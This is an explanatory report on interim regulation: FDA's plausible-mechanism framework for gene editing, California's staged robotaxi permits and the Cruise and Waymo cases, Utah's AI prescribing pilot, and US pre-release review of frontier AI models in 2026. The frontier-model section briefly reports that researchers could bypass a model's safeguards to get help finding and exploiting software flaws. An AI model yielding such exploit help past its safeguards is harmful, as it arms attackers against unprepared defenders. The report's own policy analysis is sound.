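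Annual renewal did not solve this problem in Europe either. The EU conditionally authorised Translarna, another Duchenne drug, in July 2014. The drug missed its main endpoint in trials reported in 2015 and 2022, but the European Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025. At each renewal, regulators faced families who believed the drug was helping and who had few alternatives. An expiry date makes regulators reconsider an approval, but they can still renew it.

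### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

KJ's treatment corrected a mutation that hardly any other patient shares, so no company could run an ordinary confirmatory trial of it. In November 2025 two FDA leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Draft guidance followed on 23 February 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), lists five things a developer should do.

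1. Identify a specific genetic or cellular abnormality that causes the disease.
2. Design a treatment that acts on that abnormality or close to it.
3. Use good records of what happens to untreated patients.
4. Confirm that the treatment reached and changed its target.
5. Show that patients improved.

Under the framework, a developer still needs substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the FDA expects to accept one small, well-designed trial together with supporting evidence, such as laboratory proof of the edit. The framework adds no new legal type of approval. Researchers should start observing patients as soon as they identify them, before the treatment is ready, and then compare each patient's progress after treatment with their progress before it and with that of untreated patients. They must explain why a randomised trial is not feasible. This design works best when the effect is large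 and rapid. If a disease worsens slowly or unpredictably, a patient may do well for a year for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

The fourth step gives the framework a stronger basis than a surrogate alone would, because a developer has to connect the change in the patient to a change in the cause of the disease. This step can be difficult, as it was for KJ, whose doctors took no liver sample. The draft allows supporting laboratory evidence, which may have to fill such gaps.

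A second FDA draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, published on 27 October 2026, would let one licence cover many versions of a treatment. Patients with the same disease often have different mutations, and a separate application for each mutation would cost more than the treatment could earn. According to *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, a summary by Michigan's biotechnology association, MichBio, the developer would define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide molecule that directs the editor to a mutation. A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change and might need only laboratory tests, including a search for unintended edits, instead of a new trial. The developer would need FDA approval before widening the limits.

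A shared licence could also improve follow-up, since 30 patients with 30 mutations could reveal a side effect that no single case would. But a flaw in the common editor could harm everyone who received any version. The FDA expects to require safety studies after approval, and it generally wants the confirmatory trial to have started before it grants accelerated approval. If that trial fails or the company neglects it, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval, although this cannot undo edits patients have already received.

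Developers cannot yet rely on either document as settled policy. The FDA lists the February guidance as a draft not for implementation, and comments on the October draft closed on 27 November 2026. A June draft on reusing data from related products was also neither final nor binding when Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) described it. On 14 October the agency announced a broader plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, as Jensen reported in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026).

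The main dispute is over which diseases the framework should cover. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for mutations that affect one or a few people. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they point out that the draft limits it to such cases, while FDA leaders have said publicly that they would not limit it this way. The 2025 article suggested using it for common diseases with unmet needs. A common disease has enough patients for a randomised trial, so the argument that no better evidence is possible would not apply. HeartSheet and Collategene treated fairly common conditions, and both had a plausible mechanism.

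## Staged permits: autonomous vehicles

A staged permit is a licence that widens as its holder shows safe operation at each stage. It limits how many people a product can affect until the developer has more evidence, whereas conditional approval lets a company sell to every eligible patient at once.

A staged permit also differs from a one-off exemption because the regulator announces in advance what the next stage is and what evidence it will require. A drone company that wanted to go beyond its FAA exemption had to make a new case. Under a staged permit, the regulator can also send a company back to an earlier stage without stopping all its work. California's permits for autonomous vehicles are the best-known example.

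### California's four stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers as a business. The DMV's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014. Rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The latest revision, dated 28 April 2026, appears in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

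| Stage | Agency | Main conditions for a driverless car | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Trials away from public roads first, a trained test driver, $5 million of insurance or equivalent, no fares | Two years, renewable |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver, no fares | Two years, renewable |
| Deployment | DMV | 50,000 miles of driverless testing | No end date |
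| Passenger service | CPUC | A DMV permit, a carrier's permit and CPUC authorization | Carrier's permit renewed every three years |

At each DMV stage, the company must also submit a description of its safety case, which must cover equipment faults, cybersecurity, daily operations, the safety of the AI, and hazards that arise without a fault (the subject of ISO 21448). The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The DMV approves deployment if it is satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk", but the rules set no numerical limit for that risk.

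The mileage requirement cannot supply the missing number. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, roughly the figure Waymo uses for its cities, they average 0.2 injury crashes per 50,000 miles. A system five times as dangerous would average one, but would still have a 37% chance (e^−1) of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The test miles can reveal a very dangerous system, but the DMV has to judge a moderately dangerous one from the safety case and from smaller incidents.

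The CPUC's stage is itself divided into steps. According to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision, the agency created pilot programmes for free rides in 2018, first with a driver in the car and then without one, and in 2020 added programmes that let companies charge fares. Only three companies have received a driverless deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly, which counts six that have received permission to test without a driver and 36 with permission to test with one.

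A deployment permit covers particular places, types of road, hours and conditions. A company must apply to amend the permit if it wants to add to these or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It must also update its safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive at least 25,000 test miles in the conditions it wants to add. A new version of the driving software does not require an amendment, so a company can change how its cars drive without a new review as long as they keep to the same roads and hours.

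Waymo's case shows how slowly staged permits can expand. On 21 November 2025, the DMV added the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California to Waymo's permitted area (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). On 28 January 2026, Waymo filed its request for passenger service with the CPUC, which approved it with effect from 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026). The CPUC's decision allowed Waymo to start rides in Sacramento and San Diego (CBS News, *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*, 2026).

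### What the 2026 revision added

The DMV now collects data that is more informative about daily driving. Companies with deployment permits must report each quarter how many miles their vehicles drove and how often a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. Before deployment, companies must also report hard braking during tests. For years, California's best-known figure was the number of disengagements, occasions when a test driver or the software ended automated driving. Companies counted disengagements differently, and a cautious test driver made a company look worse.

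The rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, to direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Under the same rules, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours. From 2028, a separate state law will allow fines of up to $10,000 if a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

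The revision also opened the staged permits to heavy trucks, which had been excluded. A truck developer needs 500,000 test miles at each stage, compared with 50,000 for lighter vehicles, but may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

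### Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

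Cruise employees met state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 people at the company already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. The employees planned to play the full video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. They also omitted it from a written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and from statements to journalists.

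The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately, because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver.

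Two days later the company stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The penalties came a year later.

| Authority | Date | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | Withholding information about the collision | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
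| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | A false report to a federal investigation | $500,000 |

These sums total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi business. The company cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause, but Cruise had never resumed paid driverless rides.

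The DMV withdrew its permission 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video. The FDA needed years to remove Makena. The DMV could act quickly because Cruise had no right to keep driving while it argued its case. Under the current rules, a company can get a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime.

The case also showed how much a regulator depends on what a company tells it. The DMV had no footage of its own and did not get the facts for nearly two weeks. Regaining the regulators' trust was harder for Cruise than correcting the software, which it could do within weeks. A company can now lose its permit at once for giving a misleading account, so its employees have a strong reason to mention bad news even if officials have not asked about it.

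The rules still leave a gap in the evidence, because the recorder they require in each car only has to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the woman after the first impact, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed the dragging. The DMV can demand other video and data, but it has to know that something happened to request the right material.

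### A partial withdrawal

In 2026 the DMV gained explicit power to restrict part of a permit, such as by reducing a fleet or excluding a type of road. It used this power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the restriction covers both the deployment and driverless-testing permits.

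Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only about a year. It paused them in May 2026 over difficulty with construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The rides later resumed, but on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

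The DMV acted even though the incident on Highway 101 involved no collision or injuries, because it found an "imminent hazard". Its rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if a company keeps operating while investigators finish their work. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states. It can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume freeway rides, it must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

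This response was more proportionate than a full suspension, and a regulator with a milder option may be willing to act earlier. Still, it came after a recall had failed to fix the fault. The DMV could have kept Waymo's cars off freeways in the summer until the company had shown that the new software worked, but it had gained the power to do so only weeks before the recall began.

### Federal exemptions and crash reports

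In the United States, states license driving, while NHTSA sets standards for the vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against these standards, many of which were written for a human driver who needs mirrors, a windscreen and pedals. A vehicle with no place for a driver usually needs an exemption, but Waymo has not needed one because its cars have kept the usual controls.

Under Part 555 of the federal regulations, NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period, normally for two years. The applicant must show, for example, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, or that the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety. The cap limits the harm from a mistake, but it also makes it hard for a manufacturer to recover the cost of designing a new vehicle.

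In February 2020 Nuro received the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle, the R2, a small delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. NHTSA took more than a year to decide. It let the R2 omit mirrors, a conventional windscreen and a reversing camera, since there was no driver to use them. The exemption allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, but the company made far fewer, and in 2024 it turned to licensing its software to other companies.

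Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a passenger vehicle without a steering wheel. In 2022 it certified that the vehicle met the federal standards, and NHTSA began to investigate the certification. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025 and granted Zoox an exemption for research and demonstration, which did not cover paid rides. Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption, which it needed to run a commercial service.

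Zoox also needed state exemptions, because CPUC rules require a 19-point inspection of parts such as windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors and a speedometer. In pilot programmes these exemptions last 12 months and can be renewed once, although pilots often run longer. Nobody had contested any of them by September 2026, when Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed that no vehicle should need an exemption for equipment that the law does not otherwise require, and that other routine exemptions should last as long as the company's authorization.

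In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the federal cap in stages, from 25,000 vehicles per manufacturer in the first year to 100,000 in the third. The Senate never passed it, so the cap in Part 555 does not depend on how well the first 2,500 vehicles perform.

NHTSA has been more successful at collecting information. In June 2021, after few companies had published voluntary self-assessments, it ordered developers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash. Since June 2025 they have had five days, and they no longer need to report minor driverless-vehicle crashes that cause $1,000 or less in damage.

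The change reduced paperwork, but NHTSA may now learn of a serious crash four days later than before. California requires companies to send it the same reports, and its rules keep the June 2025 requirements in force within the state even if NHTSA rescinds the order. The federal order does not require companies to report miles driven, so NHTSA's data alone cannot show whether one fleet crashes more often than another. California's quarterly mileage reports make that comparison possible.

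### Limits on speed, numbers and territory

Other regulators have built stages into rules for whole classes of vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first international regulation for a system that takes over the driving and lets the human look away. It covered only lane keeping at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes.

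Governments agreed on the higher speed in June 2022, when hardly any cars with approved systems were on the road. Mercedes-Benz had obtained the first German approval under the regulation only six months earlier. The low first limit reduced the risk, but the amendment was based mainly on engineering analysis and testing, with little experience from customer use. Manufacturers still had to prove that their systems could handle the higher speed. Mercedes obtained approval for 95 kilometres per hour in Germany in December 2024.

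The European Union instead limited the number of vehicles. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles let manufacturers get approval only for small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. That is enough for a taxi service in several cities but not for a mass-market car.

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 deals with technology that existing vehicle rules do not fit. It works in five steps.

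1. The manufacturer explains to a national approval authority why its technology is incompatible with a rule, and submits test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe and as clean as the rule requires.
2. The authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and informs the European Commission and the other member states.
3. Authorities in other countries may accept the provisional approval on their territory.
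4. The Commission decides whether to authorise an approval for the whole EU, and may attach restrictions such as a maximum number of vehicles.
5. If it agrees, it must start adapting the rule that did not fit. If it refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

Article 39 thus stages approval by territory. It is unusual among interim tools because each successful case obliges the Commission to work on the permanent rule. Section 333, which the FAA used to exempt drones, imposed no such duty.

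A broader UN regulation on automated driving is meant to cover systems that can drive without human supervision. A UN working party endorsed a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote planned for June. New UN vehicle regulations usually take effect six months or more after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the end of 2026. The draft relies on safety cases, tests, audits of how manufacturers manage safety, and reporting once the vehicles are in use. It has no single pass mark like the speed limit in Regulation 157.

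Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and expects to have the full system ready in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government moved pilots of driverless taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026. A company needs a permit of up to five years for each service, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Waymo and the British developer Wayve, which is working with Uber, both chose London for their first British services.

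| Arrangement | Limit | How the limit can widen |
|---|---|---|
| Part 555 | 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer | Only if Congress changes the law |
| UN Regulation 157 | 60 km/h at first | Amendment for all manufacturers, then approval of each system |
| EU rules of 2022 | 1,500 passenger cars of each type a year | Amendment by the Commission |
| Article 39 | One country at first | Acceptance by other countries, or authorization by the Commission |
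| British pilots | A named service and area | A new or varied permit |

Of these, only Article 39 and the British permits are tied to an individual company's evidence, as California's are. A speed limit or a cap on vehicle numbers is easier to check, but it applies equally to careful and careless manufacturers.

### How safe are the driverless fleets?

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, because it has driven far more miles without a human at the wheel than any other American company. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's deployed driving in California alone at 61.5 million miles since 2023.

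Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles with insurance claims for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims (88% fewer) and two injury claims (92% fewer). It also had far fewer claims than expected for human drivers of recent car models, so the age of other people's cars does not explain the difference.

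In 2025 Waymo's own researchers published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used official crash records from the same places and similar roads, and adjusted for unreported minor injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. By November 2026, according to Potter, the company was claiming reductions of 95% in serious crashes and 82% in crashes with injuries.

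These differences are large and probably reflect a real advantage. An insurance claim is also harder for a company to define in its own favour than a disengagement. But Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the company chose where and when to operate. The results are not evidence about other developers' vehicles, which use different software and sensors.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. American traffic kills about 1.26 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule used for the gene therapy trials, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles (3 ÷ 1.26 × 100 million) without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that.

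The comparisons also covered city streets, not freeways, and counted only crashes, so they would not include three cars that drive into a closed work zone and hit nobody. Waymo's good average is therefore compatible with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard. A system can be much safer than people in ordinary traffic and still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation, which is a good reason to grant permission separately for each type of road.

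### A staged permit to prescribe

Utah has applied the same idea to a small part of medicine. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which AI software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

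| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

Utah can set these conditions because the law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. It chose a use in which most mistakes would be minor and a patient can stop the treatment. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, a narrower task in which a clinician has made the original decision.

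The patient numbers are large enough to reveal common errors. If the AI made a harmful choice for 1% of patients, there would be a 63% chance of at least one case among the first 100 (1 − 0.99^100) and a 99% chance among the first 500. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably appear only later, when a doctor sees only a sample of cases. Reviewers might also miss an error that the record doesn't show, such as a rash that the software mistook for acne.

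The stages in Becker's account depend on how many patients the AI has treated. California requires a certain number of miles, but the DMV must also be satisfied with the results before a company advances. Setting a maximum error rate before the first patient, above which the Utah pilot could not advance, would serve the same purpose. Nolla could also replace the model behind its service after the 500th patient, and the old model's record would then be weak evidence of how the new one performs. Restarting the count after a major change would address this but give the doctors more work.

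## Pre-release review of frontier models in the United States

No US federal law requires a company to get a permit before it releases an AI model, but in 2026 the government began to influence when the most capable models reached the public. Its main tool was pre-release review, in which a government or its partners examine a model before the public may use it. President Trump ordered a voluntary form of review in June. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and critics concluded that no large developer could safely refuse to take part in the reviews.

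### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). In late June the White House was still pressing Meta to sign an agreement (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

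CAISI could tell a developer what it had found but had no power to delay a release. The early agreements also gave the public no view of the testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

Anthropic's Mythos model made this arrangement look inadequate. In April 2026 the company announced that it would not release Mythos generally because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and, after negotiations, to the federal government, so that they could prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) observed that developers now knew about such abilities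 weeks or months before the small businesses and local governments that would have to defend themselves.

Ball and Frazier also found no convincing legal basis for the president to make review compulsory. The closest was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defence contracts priority and collect information about industrial capacity, but neither power clearly covers making a company hand over a model for testing. They proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI each model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could use an existing emergency fund to help likely victims.

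The Trump administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). It then drafted an order for voluntary review with a 90-day window, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had called the president because he worried that a voluntary system could become a licensing system and slow American companies. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window.

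The length of the review window affects how many models are under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, reviewers would have about six models to review at any time under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day one. Delays also matter more when the field moves quickly. At the doubling time METR measured, time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90.

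### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review in Section 3, but much of the order concerns the government's own defences. Under Section 2, agencies are to secure their networks, and the Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA is also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

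| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Officials create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" | The threshold, and how a developer could contest the decision |
| 3(b)(i) | A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered | Whether the NSA may designate a model without a request |
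| 3(b)(ii) | A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners | What happens if officials find a danger |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and officials together choose the trusted partners | Who qualifies, and how long their early access lasts |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits | Whatever powers officials have under other laws |
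| 5(c) | The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court | Any remedy for a developer that officials treat unfairly |

The definition of "covered" is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for releasing it to anyone else, though news reports often described the period as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) concludes that a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. That may be sensible for a very dangerous model, but the order gives no criteria for making that decision.

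The order also moved the main decision from a civilian office to an intelligence agency. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the bodies that officials must consult about the benchmark. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI kept testing, but outsiders lost their best source of information about the results.

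### The events of summer 2026

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had just released. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide.

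According to public reports, a US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and get unrestricted help in finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Wall Street Journal named Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the person who raised the concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this to Congress. He testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, and identified CAISI as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

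On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions. They asked whether other available models had the same abilities, whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

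Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This was much like an emergency authorization for defenders, but without a declared emergency. The letter did not ease the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, the department reversed more of the restriction, though S&P Global describes the reversal as partial.

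OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

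Officials finished the framework for voluntary review by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

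Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a late change could make the test results out of date.

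The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could also share them with foreign governments.

### The five questions

The five questions for interim tools have uneven answers under this framework. Only developers of closed models that cross a secret threshold may act, so many companies with less advanced systems will probably never qualify. The evidence comes from the classified benchmark and from what officials learn during their access. It could be much better than the written self-assessments that NHTSA collected from carmakers, because the government can test the model itself. But a company preparing for the review cannot know what result would cause trouble.

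The limits are tight while the government holds the model but vague once trusted partners have it. The known reporting duty, which takes the form of access logs, also applies only during the review period. Nothing in the order requires a developer to tell the government how a model behaves once millions of people use it. The FDA discovered the rare heart inflammation from COVID-19 vaccines at that stage, after millions of people had received them. State laws on incident reporting fill part of the gap in the order.

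The order has no end date. It does not lapse when a standards body publishes a test of cyber abilities, and it does not require officials to work towards one. It is provisional in that a president can revoke it at any time, but a later administration could leave it in place for years.

### Is it licensing in fact?

Section 3(c) rules out compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created it anyway.

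1. A licensing system exists wherever officials set the standard for a product, control who may have it and when, and can make a company suffer for going ahead without them.
2. The administration sets the standard through the classified benchmark.
3. It controlled access to GPT-5.6 and the date of its general release.
4. It showed with Anthropic that it can force a model off the market.
5. A developer therefore needs the government's approval in practice, whatever the order calls it.

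The benchmark supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Tillipman, who studies government contracts, compares the designation to a risk label rather than a seal of approval. It marks models for special handling, and nobody outside the process knows of a minimum score for release.

The evidence about GPT-5.6 is stronger, because OpenAI itself said it had limited the launch at the government's request. But this was a single case, and OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process.

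The Anthropic case does not clearly support the Center for American Progress's description of the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. On 12 June there was no framework to comply with, Anthropic had welcomed the order, and Representative Ami Bera later praised the company's cooperation. Kessler's July remarks to Congress are better evidence of a threat. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that heard this would reasonably consider it safer to cooperate voluntarily.

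Defenders of the system can reply that participation is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the government test their models for two years before the order, and they have their own reasons to continue, since no company wants to skip a free test and then release a model that causes a wave of cyberattacks. Meta had not signed an agreement by late June and continued to operate, and the framework does not cover developers that publish their weights.

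The disclaimer gives less protection than it appears to, because it states only that section 3 does not authorise licensing. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department's letter relied on one of them. The letter therefore does not contradict the text of the order, but a company that read the order on 2 June could not have predicted what would happen on 12 June.

Tillipman expects government purchasing to also put pressure on developers to submit models for review. An agency buying an AI service could at first favour suppliers whose models had been through the review, and later consider only those suppliers. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as White House guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies before Congress wrote it into law. The effect could reach developers with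 no federal contracts, because contractors pass such requirements on to their own suppliers. This is a prediction, but every major American developer wants federal business. They had also seen the Defense Department designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, though a court temporarily blocked that decision.

Frazier and Rozenshtein offer a different defence, that some orderly review is better than none. Writing when the order appeared dead, they argued that without it officials would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious attack, they argued, a government with no procedure would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. The Commerce Department improvised in June, ten days after Trump signed the order. This does not refute their argument, because the framework was not ready until August, but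 it does mean that the order alone could not provide the stability they hoped for. A secret framework also provides little stability to anyone who has not read it.

Critics on the right share much of this concern. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind a result.

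For a large American developer of closed models, the system now works much like licensing, without the protections that usually come with a licence, such as published rules and a prompt hearing. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

Tillipman would publish the general method and the meaning of a designation, but keep the questions and attack methods confidential so that developers could not game the test. CAISI would run the public standard and accredit outside testers, and the NSA would contribute threat information in a classified annex. A company could then challenge how officials applied the standard without seeing every question.

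### The dispute over export law

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, which is why the June letter applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

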